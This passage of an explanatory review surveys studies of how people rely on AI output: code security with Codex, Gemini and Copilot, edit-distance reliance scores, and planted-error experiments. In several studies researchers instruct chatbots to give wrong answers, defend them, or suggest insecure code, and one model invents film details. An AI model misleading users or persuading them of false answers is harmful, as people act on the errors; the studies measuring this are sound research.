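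The AI group gave only 31 fully secure answers, so 87% of them is 27 answers. Seven of the 31 came from the C task, on which nobody copied any AI output. A program written from scratch also has a large edit distance from the AI's version, so a large distance does not prove that the programmer edited AI code. Thirteen of the 31 did not fully solve the task, and a broken fragment can differ greatly from everything the AI wrote and still contain no security mistake.

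The 87% also doesn't show how likely heavily edited code is to be secure, which is what a programmer would want to know. Working that out requires the percentage of insecure answers that were heavily edited, which the paper doesn't give. If half of the AI group's other 134 answers were heavily edited, 27 of 94 heavily edited answers (29%) would be secure, compared with 4 of 71 lightly edited ones (6%). Most heavily edited answers would then still be insecure, though the real figure could be higher or lower.

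Skill could produce the same pattern even if editing didn't make the answers more secure. Someone who knows that a cipher is weak will replace it, and will probably avoid other mistakes too. Participants who changed the assistant's "temperature", a setting that controls how varied its output is, also gave fewer insecure answers on four of the five tasks. On encryption, 20% of their answers were insecure, compared with 70% for those who didn't change it. The setting may have helped, but the people who changed it may just have been more careful or skilled.

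### Why did "Lost at C" find so little harm?

An experiment with another Codex model gave a more reassuring result. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C. Half of the students saw AI suggestions as they typed and could accept or ignore each one. Three of the researchers then read all the code together and recorded every security bug, which took 66 person-hours.

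Sandoval and colleagues designed their experiment to rule out a large harm rather than to detect a small one. They tested whether students with AI had at most 10% more severe bugs per line than students without it. The results supported this for functions that compiled, meaning the computer could turn them into a runnable program (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the basic tests, the evidence fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The researchers took the 10% margin from medical trials and acknowledge that software security has no agreed standard.

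Counting bugs per line also favoured the AI group because it wrote longer programs, averaging 281 lines compared with 248. Counting per function slightly favoured the students without AI, who had 2.09 severe bugs in code that compiled. Students with AI had 2.21, about 6% more.

The two experiments' results conflict less than their headlines suggest. C was the only language both tested, and Perry and colleagues found no clear harm in C either. Sandoval looks back on the question in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (2026) and notes that C programmers make many mistakes with or without AI, which can hide a difference between groups. He adds that the answer "could flip" for web programs, where other kinds of bugs dominate.

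The kind of mistake probably matters too. In the Python tasks, security often depended on one choice, such as which cipher or library to use, so a bad suggestion from the AI could make the code insecure for everyone who accepted it. In C, security depended on dozens of small checks that students also forgot when working without AI. Sandoval and colleagues examined five programs written entirely by Codex and found 2.02 severe bugs per function that compiled, about the same as in the unassisted students' code, so copying from Codex would do little extra damage.

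The suggestions in *Lost at C* were also usually only a few lines long, while participants in the other study could request a whole solution. A programmer who accepts code in small pieces still has to work out how they fit together. This may have kept the students more involved, although neither experiment tested that.

*Lost at C* provides better evidence on editing. The researchers compared the finished programs with the suggestions students had accepted. Suggestions kept word for word made up 16% of the lines and contained 16% of the bugs. Suggestions the students had modified made up 18% of the lines and contained 20% of the bugs, so editing did not noticeably reduce the number of bugs. Some edits only changed details such as variable names, which a student can do without noticing that the code writes past the end of its memory.

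*Lost at C* cannot show whether the students knew about the bugs they submitted, because they never rated the security of their code. The final questionnaire covered only their backgrounds.

### Do programmers judge code from newer assistants better?

Newer models have long since replaced Codex, so the error rates from both experiments are weak evidence about current assistants. Later papers still often cite Perry and colleagues as showing that AI makes programmers write less secure code while feeling more confident in it. Two experiments published in 2026 used newer models to measure code security and programmers' beliefs about it again, and neither clearly reproduced that combination.

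In the larger study, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues hired 159 freelance developers to build part of a website where users register, log in and keep a list of links. They asked the developers to pay attention to security. One group had no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. The researchers gave each working solution a point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided. The developers also rated how secure their own solution was.

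| Group | Working solutions | Average security score (out of 5) | Developers' own rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47 | 1.81 | 5.23 |
| Free Gemini | 41 | 2.07 | 5.41 |
| Paid Gemini | 50 | 2.26 | 5.48 |

The developers with Gemini wrote slightly more secure code and were slightly more confident in its security. The differences in security could be due to chance (p = 0.077 across the three groups). All three groups rated their code well above the middle of the 7-point scale, although the average solution avoided only about two of the five weaknesses. The two scales can't be compared directly, but developers who knew their code had three serious weaknesses are unlikely to have rated it above 5.

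Some programmers had probably never thought of the weaknesses they missed, so they had no reason to be less confident because of them. About 95% of solutions, with or without AI, were open to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website sends commands in a logged-in user's name. Only four participants mentioned guarding against it. Far fewer solutions were open to SQL injection, which developers seemed to know about.

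Gemini users estimated that they had adopted about 57% of its suggestions. They rated their trust in Gemini to write secure code at 4.2 out of 7 for the free version and 4.1 for the paid one, lower than they rated their own solutions. This comparison is rough because the two questions were worded differently, but it suggests that many users thought they had caught the AI's mistakes. Because everyone worked remotely, the researchers could not verify that the group without AI had avoided it. Any undetected use would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it should.

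The other experiment used a stricter standard. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks. Each developer did one with GitHub Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other without AI. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The other, harder task was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. The researchers told the developers that their code would be assessed for security.

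Copilot helped people produce working code. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers succeeded with it, compared with 10 of 22 without. But none of the solutions the researchers assessed was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, for instance, nobody's code checked that the server's certificate matched its name, so an attacker with a certificate for a different site could intercept the traffic.

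After each task, developers rated the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". The published percentages imply that 31 of 44 agreed after using Copilot, and the same number agreed after working without it. Three disagreed after using Copilot and eight after working without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Five of the eight had worked on the Gmail task, where more than half of the developers without AI never got their code fully working, so some may have disagreed because they doubted that their code worked at all.

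Most developers in this experiment wrongly agreed that their code was "fully secure", and using AI made no clear difference. Because none of the code was secure, the result cannot show whether they were better at judging secure code than insecure code. "Fully secure" is also a demanding standard, and developers who agreed may have meant only that their code was reasonably safe.

#### Doubting the AI without checking its code

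Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security in their requests to Copilot. One of them asked it to review the finished Gmail code but didn't act on its several recommendations, which included storing access credentials safely. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the saved conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption settings, but only 42% of the missing server-name checks. Many developers could therefore have learned about at least one of their mistakes by asking Copilot about security.

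Doubting AI code in general does not seem to lead programmers to ask about its security. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them code with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most rated their trust in AI code between 4 and 7 out of 10, and many said they did not fully trust it with security. Yet none mentioned security in their first request to Gemini, although they had discussed it in the interview minutes earlier. Only two found security flaws that the task description had not pointed out.

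One of those two noticed that the AI's code for updating a profile accepted any user ID sent with the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. The remaining 12 either did not check for security or were satisfied with code that still had problems. The study was small, had no group working without AI, and did not collect confidence ratings for each piece of code. The developers were also not asked to write secure code, and one said he would not have accepted the same result at work.

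For *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, a study of password storage, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave most of their 76 freelance developers a version of ChatGPT manipulated to suggest insecure code. According to Bappy and colleagues' summary, developers often trusted suggestions such as MD5, an outdated method of scrambling passwords, and failed to check them properly. A later study of password storage, *The AI tool can’t make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026), found that participants tended to put convenience before security, but that explicit security instructions could change this.

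#### When the AI writes straight into the program

The models in these user studies are also out of date, and many programmers now use coding agents that write directly into a project's files instead of copying code from a panel. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, found that in 41% of cases the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that users saved to their projects. According to an automated scanner, changes written almost entirely by agents introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone, compared with about 1.2 times for changes that people and agents wrote together. Human involvement may have helped, but people may also hand whole tasks to agents when security matters less or when they know less about the subject. The sessions don't include ratings of how secure users thought the code was.

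Current agents are far more capable than Codex but can still repeat mistakes already in a project. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and every agent wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. Asking an agent to explain its code can reveal this, as 76.5% of the explanations in the study attributed the vulnerable choice to similar code elsewhere in the project.

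## How much of the AI's text do people keep, and what does edit distance show?

People who start from an AI's draft often keep most of it, but the amount they keep doesn't show whether they kept its mistakes. Edit distance is a popular way to measure that amount because a program can calculate it without any information about the subject, which also means it doesn't distinguish corrections from changes of style.

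### Counting the changes

*Levenshtein distance*, the usual form of edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Researchers can count these changes in characters or in words. Twenty changed words are a lot in a paragraph and very few in a long report, so researchers often divide the distance (LD) by the length of the longer text:

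Normalised distance = LD / max(length of draft, length of final text)

Subtracting the result from 1 gives a reliance score:

Reliance = 1 − LD / max(length of draft, length of final text)

A score of 1 means that the user changed nothing, and a score near 0 means that almost no word stayed in place.

Suppose an AI writes about the treaty that ended the Spanish–American War, "The treaty was signed in Paris in May 1898." The right month is December, and one user corrects the error by replacing "May" with "December". That is one substitution in nine words, so the normalised distance is 0.11 and the reliance score is 0.89.

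Another user rewrites the sentence as "May 1898 saw delegates conclude it in the French capital", which has ten words. Changing the AI's sentence into this one with the fewest edits leaves only one word, "in", where it was. The six words before "in" are substituted, and "May 1898" becomes "the French capital" through two substitutions and an insertion. The distance is 9, so the reliance score is 0.10. By this measure, the second user barely relied on the AI, but they still copied the wrong month.

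| Final sentence | Distance | Reliance score | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty was signed in Paris in May 1898 | 0 of 9 | 1.00 | Wrong |
| The treaty was signed in Paris in December 1898 | 1 of 9 | 0.89 | Right |
| The treaty was concluded in Paris in May 1898 | 1 of 9 | 0.89 | Wrong |
| In May 1898 the treaty was signed in Paris | 6 of 9 | 0.33 | Wrong |
| May 1898 saw delegates conclude it in the French capital | 9 of 10 | 0.10 | Wrong |

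The fourth sentence contains the same nine words as the AI's, in a different order. Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving a phrase, so it counts the move as three deletions and three insertions. Adding text also lowers the score, so someone who keeps all of a 300-word AI draft and adds 300 words of their own scores 0.50.

### From pasted press releases to edited abstracts

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment from the first months after ChatGPT's release. Marketers, grant writers, consultants and other professionals did realistic writing tasks, such as press releases and delicate emails, and half could use ChatGPT for their second task. In the working paper, which covers 444 people, 68% of those offered ChatGPT said they submitted its first output without editing it.

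In a later version of the paper, with 453 people, Noy and Zhang put that figure at 33%, and another 53% said they edited before submitting. The two versions are hard to reconcile on this point, but both figures are self-reported. The researchers also saved a copy of each participant's text every minute, and the results from those copies are more consistent. In the working paper, participants stayed active for about three minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text. In the later version, even those who reported editing averaged only 3.3 minutes, and most of them stopped within two. Much of the editing was superficial, such as filling in a placeholder or rearranging a sentence.

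Some people preferred ChatGPT's text to work they had already finished. After the second task, the researchers showed some participants what they had written for the first task without ChatGPT, and 19% of them replaced it with ChatGPT's version.

None of this shows overreliance. Professional graders scored ChatGPT's raw output about as high as the work of participants who had used it, and participants who edited longer did not tend to get better grades. ChatGPT also cut the average time on the task from 27 minutes to 16. Pasting and submitting was a sensible choice on these tasks, which did not require precise facts. The experiment could not show what the same people would have done with a press release that gave the wrong date. In the same year, Dell'Acqua and colleagues also studied management consultants and measured how much of the AI's text they kept in their answers.

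Newer studies define retained text more carefully. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) measures the share of an essay's characters that came from the AI's suggestions. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) counts a phrase as the AI's only if it appears in an AI reply and not in the prompt that produced that reply. Otherwise, when people paste in their own notes for the AI to polish, comparing the reply with the final text would credit the AI with the users' own sentences.

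In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers editing scientific abstracts made substantially fewer edits when an AI had written the abstract. The difference came mainly from features of the text, such as readability. Researchers who used AI often or trusted it highly did not edit AI-written abstracts differently from the others. Those who felt more confident before editing tended to change less, but this result could be due to chance (p = 0.074). People may well leave text alone because they are sure of it, but the evidence for that is weak so far.

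### PaperTrail: less trust, but no more editing

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) measured edit distance, trust and confidence in the same people. The researchers asked 26 scientists and engineers at NASA to edit two AI-written drafts of about 300 words. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism. Participants could question a chatbot about the papers while they worked.

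Each participant used a different interface for each draft. The baseline interface linked the chatbot's answers to passages in the papers, as many commercial chatbots do. The other interface, PaperTrail, split each answer into separate claims and showed which ones matched claims in the papers. It also listed relevant claims that the answer had left out.

| | Baseline | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
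| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance score (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |

PaperTrail lowered trust, but participants did not edit significantly more and were not significantly less confident in the result. The experiment had only 26 participants, so it could have missed a real change. The published test result for confidence is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.9 points to a rise of about 0.5.

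Time pressure probably explains part of the gap between trust and editing. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per draft, and the chatbot took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time, and one wrote that they relied on the AI more because of it. The interface may have contributed too, because PaperTrail checked the chatbot's answers but not the draft. A participant who saw an unsupported claim in an answer still had to work out whether the draft had the same problem.

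#### What a score of 0.75 leaves open

Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not grade the final texts, a limitation they acknowledge, so we don't know whether the participants' edits removed errors. The amount of text kept can't settle this. Suppose a draft makes 20 claims, 16 right and four wrong, and two editors each keep 15. The first keeps 12 right claims and three wrong ones, so 80% of the remaining claims are right, the same as in the draft. The second keeps 15 right claims and no wrong ones, which makes the text more accurate even though both editors kept the same number of claims.

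People who try to check the AI's text can also get a high reliance score. One participant made no edits but asked the chatbot several questions to verify its accuracy, and received a score of 1.00, the same as someone who submitted the draft unread. Martin-Boyle and colleagues add that some participants may have left text alone because they expected PaperTrail to warn them of problems.

The amount of text people kept was also a poor indicator of their confidence. The correlation between the reliance score and confidence was 0.24 with the baseline interface and −0.06 with PaperTrail, and with so few participants, neither is reliably different from zero. People who trusted the AI more tended to be much more confident in their final text, with correlations of about 0.6 in both conditions. However, the confidence questions covered the edits and the quality of the text, so someone could report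 high confidence while doubting one of the facts.

Before counting changes, the researchers' program removed common words such as "the" and "in" and reduced the rest to their dictionary forms. Both steps affect the scores. The treaty sentence, for example, is left with five words: "treaty", "sign", "Paris", "May" and "1898". Correcting the month changes one word of five, which gives a score of 0.80 instead of 0.89. Reliance scores are not directly comparable between papers that prepare the text differently.

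The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study. Some had spent less than ten minutes on each task without using the system's features, and others had typed gibberish. The exclusions make sense in a test of an interface, but they probably removed some of the people who would have kept the most text.

### Copying leaves out most of the influence

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) compared a log of what people copied from a chatbot with the wording of their essays. The 393 participants read a set of documents and argued for or against a city accepting a $19 million offer. Of the 290 who had access to a chatbot for at least part of the time, only 28 (10%) pasted any of its text into their essay, but 223 (77%) wrote essays that shared some wording with its replies.

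Zhi and colleagues measured overlap by matching each sentence in an essay with the chatbot sentence that shared the most words with it, then dividing the number of shared words by the length of the essay. Among participants with any overlap, shared words made up around half of the essay for those who had the chatbot throughout, and 34% to 40% for those who had it only for the last third of the time.

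Some of this wording did not come from the chatbot, so the overlap overstates the AI's influence, whereas the log understates it. Everyone was writing about the same offer from the same documents, and any two English sentences are likely to share words such as "the" and "to". Participants without a chatbot can't provide a baseline because they had no replies to compare their essays with, so they automatically scored zero.

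*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) addressed the missing baseline. Its 47 participants read a short story by O. Henry and each wrote two responses to it, one with an AI suggestion on screen and one without. The researchers compared every response with the AI's suggestion for that task, even when the writer had never seen the suggestion.

They measured *semantic similarity* by having a language model turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating how closely the two lists match. Identical texts score 1. People who had seen the suggestion scored 0.68 on average, compared with 0.64 for people who had not seen it, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086). Nearly all of the similarity came from writing about the same story, so a score of 0.68 doesn't by itself indicate heavy borrowing.

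Other measures showed a slightly larger change. Word overlap, the share of all distinct words in the two texts that appear in both, rose from 0.093 to 0.108. The increase came mainly from the analysis task, where the AI gave a complete answer. In the creative task it gave only an outline, and word overlap barely changed. People may borrow less wording from an outline, but the two tasks also differed in other ways.

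Semantic similarity can detect a paraphrase that edit distance misses. It would probably be high for both the corrected treaty sentence and the one about the French capital, because both describe the same event. This makes it a poor test of accuracy, since replacing "May" with "December" hardly changes what a sentence is about. Welzel and Vincent's word-overlap measure ignores digits, so a user could also change every price and year in a text without affecting that score.

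Ideas are even harder to trace. Of the 47 participants, 37 reported using the AI's suggestion, but only ten of them mentioned its wording, while 22 mentioned the direction it gave them. Someone who takes the AI's argument and writes it up in their own words may have a large edit distance and an empty copy log even when the conclusion is entirely the AI's.

Keystroke logs record more of the editing process than a comparison of two finished texts can. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) analyses 869 sessions in which people edited scientific abstracts, with 236,033 edits, about 270 per session. If a user deletes a doubtful sentence, looks up the fact and restores the sentence, the edit distance is zero, but the keystroke log shows that they reconsidered it.

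### Following errors into the final text

Checking which of the AI's errors users keep is a more direct way to measure overreliance. Liu and colleagues did this in the experiment that included the trip to Copenhagen as one of three tasks. In each task, the assistant made plausible errors and defended them if a participant objected.

| Task | Planted errors | Measure of overreliance |
|---|---|---|
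| Rank 15 items by their value for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking | How much worse the participant's ranking was with the AI than without it |
| Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered details, such as "cells" instead of "particulates" | Share of the 11 errors in the summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details | Share of the 20 errors in the itinerary |

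These measures don't take style into account. Participants have kept the error if they repeat that sneezing flushes out cells, even if they rewrite the rest of the article summary. They haven't kept it if they correct that claim and paste everything else unchanged.

The summary and trip scores divide by all the planted errors, including any that a participant never saw, so someone who wrote a short itinerary or never asked about a particular museum could score well without catching any. GPT-4 identified the false details left in the itineraries, and it may have missed some. For the survival task, the researchers rescaled the scores so that the participant whose ranking suffered least got 0 and the one whose ranking suffered most got 1. A score of 0 doesn't mean a person avoided every error.

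#### Five patterns of behaviour

Liu and colleagues also logged clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. They cut each log into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, had a program group similar windows together, and checked whether each group came mostly from people with high or low overreliance scores. They describe five patterns:

- In trip planning, people who kept many errors pasted more and edited less.
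- In the summary and trip tasks, some people with low scores read through the task page before they did anything else. This pattern never appeared in the high-scoring groups.
- In the survival task, people with high scores went back to the AI's ranking for each item, switching pages three or four times in ten seconds. Those with low scores read the reply and then ranked several items on their own.
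- In the summary task, people with high scores scrolled quickly and pasted a long passage, while those with low scores clicked on particular places and changed the wording there.
- In the survival task, nine people with high scores paused for a long time, then typed and deleted text while writing to the AI.

The last pattern suggests that doubt alone does not protect people from the AI's mistakes. One of the high scorers wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the AI "and it convinced me". Others asked sensible questions, such as why salt tablets would be useful, but they asked the same assistant that had made the mistake.

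Frequent copying and pasting predicted overreliance only in the trip-planning task. The survival task used a form with boxes to tick, so participants had little reason to paste anything. In the summary task, some careful participants also pasted the AI's text, then corrected it against the article. People's actions after pasting may matter more than the pasting itself, although the experiment can't separate the two.

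The patterns are also less certain than the number of windows suggests. A new window starts every second and carries its participant's overreliance score, so one careless participant can contribute dozens of nearly identical windows to a group. Liu and colleagues write that they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance from behaviour. They add that a 15-minute limit, low motivation or lack of knowledge could produce the same habits.

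The experiment does not show whether the people who kept the most errors were also the most confident. The researchers did not ask for confidence ratings during the tasks because such questions can change how people behave.

### When is a small edit distance overreliance?

Keeping an AI's text is overreliance only if the text was wrong. If the AI had correctly written "December 1898", a user who left the sentence alone would score 1.00 and would have relied on the AI appropriately. A user who changed "December" to "May" would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, but would score 0.89, the same as the user who corrected the original sentence.

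Without knowing which parts of the draft were right, a researcher can't tell a good edit from a bad one. Each of the other measures has a gap as well:

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | Words or characters that differ between the draft and the final text | Whether the changes corrected anything, and errors that survive in new wording |
| Copy log | Text that the user pasted from the AI | Retyped text and borrowed ideas |
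| Semantic similarity | How close two texts are in meaning | Small factual changes, and what the user would have written anyway |
| Error tracing | Known errors that remain in the final text | Errors that nobody planted or marked, and whether the user ever saw the ones that are absent |

*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) argues that reliance in writing shouldn't be measured against the AI's accuracy, because people and AI produce the text together over many rounds and its quality is open to interpretation. It argues that researchers should instead study different patterns of reliance and how each affects learning. This is a good reason not to treat an essay as one right or wrong answer. But essays and itineraries also contain dates, prices and quotations, and a reader who acts on a false one will suffer the same harm however the writer produced it.

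Error tracing comes closest to measuring overreliance, because it records both what was wrong and what the user did about it. Edit distance can also show whether people removed errors with a few precise changes or by rewriting everything. Perry and colleagues' coding experiment combined edit distance with security grades and confidence ratings. PaperTrail has no grades, and Liu and colleagues' experiment has no confidence ratings for individual claims.

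To measure calibration in edited text, researchers would also have to ask users how sure they are of every claim they keep. Rating every claim will probably make people look more closely than they would at home, so researchers may get a more natural result by asking about only a few claims after the user submits the text.

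## When the AI is wrong, do people follow it and stay confident?

When people ask an AI and get a wrong answer, most follow it, and they seem to stay about as confident as people who get a right one. The best evidence comes from three sets of experiments published in 2026. All three used planted errors and questions with short answers, which are easier to grade than edited text.

### What planted errors can show

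If an AI is right 95% of the time, someone who accepts every answer and someone who catches every mistake differ on only five questions out of 100. A researcher who waited for natural errors would collect few of them, mostly on hard questions that people might have got wrong anyway.

Researchers can plant errors to control when the AI is wrong. If they choose at random who gets a wrong answer to a question, the people who get right and wrong answers are alike on average, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the AI's answer. Researchers can also compare people given wrong answers with a group working without AI. If people could spot every mistake, they would do about as well as that group. If they do worse, some of them got questions wrong that they would have got right alone.

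Studies that plant errors in AI answers can measure whether people notice mistakes and how much accuracy they lose when they don't. They can't show that following the AI was unreasonable, because participants don't know how often it will be wrong, and someone who has found chatbots reliable has a good reason to accept another answer from one.

### "Cognitive surrender"

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

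The three experiments had 1,372 participants, who each answered seven problems. Those with AI could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. The researchers used hidden instructions to make it give the right answer to about half of the problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without AI and 238 had the chatbot:

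| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| Chatbot gives the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot gives the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Participants never opened the chatbot on nearly half of the problems where they had it, and these figures include those problems. If having the chatbot made no difference to those answers, the overall drop of 14.3 points came entirely from the 53% of wrong-chatbot problems on which people did ask it. That implies a drop of about 27 points on those problems.

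Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with "cognitive offloading", in which people use a tool but keep reasoning for themselves. The experiments recorded people's answers but didn't measure how carefully they thought, so someone who studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would count as having surrendered.

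Some participants would also have given the same wrong answer without help, since the planted error was the tempting answer and 54% of answers in the group without AI were wrong. Like the person in the Olympics example, they may merely have agreed with the chatbot. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% without AI to 31.5% with it is better evidence that the chatbot misled people, because it accounts for those who would have gone wrong anyway.

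#### Did people follow wrong answers 73% or 80% of the time?

In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, they followed the wrong answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and found the right one 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but were still wrong 7.1% of the time. The pooled rate is lower partly because it includes people who received money and feedback for their answers. They followed wrong answers only about 58% of the time.

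Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, an article for The Next Web, reported that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, but did not mention that this figure covers only cases where people had chosen to ask the AI. In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot and followed its answer on about 42% of the problems where it was wrong (0.528 × 0.798).

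#### Did confidence rise by 11.7 points or 11.7 per cent?

After the last problem in the first experiment, participants rated their overall confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 65.3 without AI and 77.0 with it, an increase of 11.7 points, or about 18%.

Some of that increase in confidence was justified. The chatbot's right answers helped more than its wrong ones hurt, so people with AI got about 51% of the problems right, roughly five points more than people without it. If the ratings are read as percentages, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 20 points without AI and about 26 with it. A 20-point gap is typical of tricky questions. When Jones and colleagues tested their own reasoning questions on people without AI, average confidence was 64% and accuracy was 47%.

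Participants also differed in how many wrong answers were available from the chatbot, so their confidence can be compared with their accuracy. Accuracy was 39.5 points lower when the chatbot's answer was wrong than when it was right, so each additional wrong answer, out of seven, should have lowered a participant's accuracy by about 5.6 points. Confidence fell by only 1.1 points per additional wrong answer, which could be due to chance, and the 95% confidence interval rules out a fall of more than about 2.9 points. Participants the chatbot often misled were therefore almost as confident as those it mostly helped.

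In the third experiment, 450 participants rated their confidence after every answer. Their confidence averaged 82.2 with the chatbot and 77.5 on a single problem without it. They answered 74.4% of problems correctly when the chatbot was right and 37.7% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not measurably differ. The same people answered with and without the chatbot, so the 4.7-point difference may partly reflect unease at losing a tool they had just been using.

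#### Money, feedback and time pressure

In the third experiment, about half of the participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned immediately whether each answer was right.

| | No money or feedback | Money and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
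| Wrong answers rejected, if people asked | 20.0% | 42.3% |

People rejected wrong answers more than twice as often and accepted right ones slightly more often, so they had not just become more suspicious of every answer. But the gap between their accuracy when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong shrank only from 38 points to 36, because they improved on every kind of problem. Their confidence did not rise with their accuracy, and if anything fell slightly (p = 0.066).

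Shaw and Nave always combined money with feedback, so it's unclear which helped. Money gives people a reason to try harder, while feedback also shows them that the chatbot makes mistakes. Jones and colleagues studied that kind of learning separately, with an adviser that was repeatedly wrong.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% without the chatbot and from 51.9% to 38.9% with it. Among participants who asked the chatbot, those with a time limit followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those without a limit, so time pressure did not clearly make people more likely to follow wrong answers. But in the pooled data, people with a time limit rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less often than people without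 one. Running out of time may explain some of this difference, because the researchers counted unanswered problems as wrong.

#### Who resisted the chatbot's errors?

People who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more and followed its wrong answers more. They filled in the trust questionnaire after the problems, so a satisfying session with the chatbot could also have raised their trust.

In the pooled data, people who did well on a two-minute intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were harder to mislead. The individual experiments were less consistent. In the first experiment, people who enjoyed thinking protected themselves mainly by asking the chatbot less often. When they did ask, they were not reliably better at rejecting a wrong answer. Intelligence test scores predicted who would resist wrong answers in the first experiment but not in the second.

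### Film questions and the loss of "I don't know"

People who doubt an AI's answer can also decline to answer, which the reasoning experiments did not measure. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five online experiments with 3,132 participants to test whether AI makes people less willing to decline.

All participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent answers. In the first experiment, participants queried the model live. In the others, they saw one of three prerecorded replies. For the uniform, which is white and red, the replies were blue, yellow with black trim, and white with dark blue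 trim.

The table shows how often people declined to answer when no money was at stake. The count includes "I don't know", blank answers and random typing, but not hesitant guesses.

| Experiment | No AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded replies | 44% | 3% |
| 2: with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% |
| 3: without confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| 4: AI's reply shown automatically | 35% | 1% |

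In the first four experiments, people could choose whether to ask the AI. In the last one, the AI's reply appeared next to the question, much like AI summaries in search results, and "I don't know" answers still almost disappeared.

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. In Study 2, when no money was at stake, accuracy was 28% without AI and 10% with it. Some people must have replaced right answers with the AI's wrong ones, because using AI only in place of "I don't know" could not have lowered accuracy.

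Participants' accuracy with AI was also close to what they would have achieved by copying every reply. One of the 18 recorded replies was acceptable under the researchers' marking scheme ("green" for the colour of a cartoon turtle), so copying them all would give a score of about 6%, or somewhat more if the markers accepted "white" for the football uniform. Participants got 7% right when the reply appeared automatically.

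#### Confidence in invented answers

Of the five experiments, only Study 2 measured confidence. When no money was at stake, people without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100, close to their accuracy of 28%. People with AI averaged 75.9, about 66 points above their accuracy. Among participants who played for money, average confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. Marcoccia and colleagues write in the abstract that confidence "nearly doubled", which describes only this group. Without money, confidence was more than two and a half times as high with AI.

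These averages probably include the questions people declined, because the researchers asked for a confidence rating after every question and don't mention excluding any. Including them could exaggerate the effect of AI, since people without it declined 17% of the questions and may have rated their confidence in "I don't know" as zero. If they all did, their average for the questions they answered would be about 36 (29.6 ÷ 0.83). If some gave a high rating because they were sure they didn't know, that average would be below 29.6. Either way, it is far below the average of 76 for people with AI.

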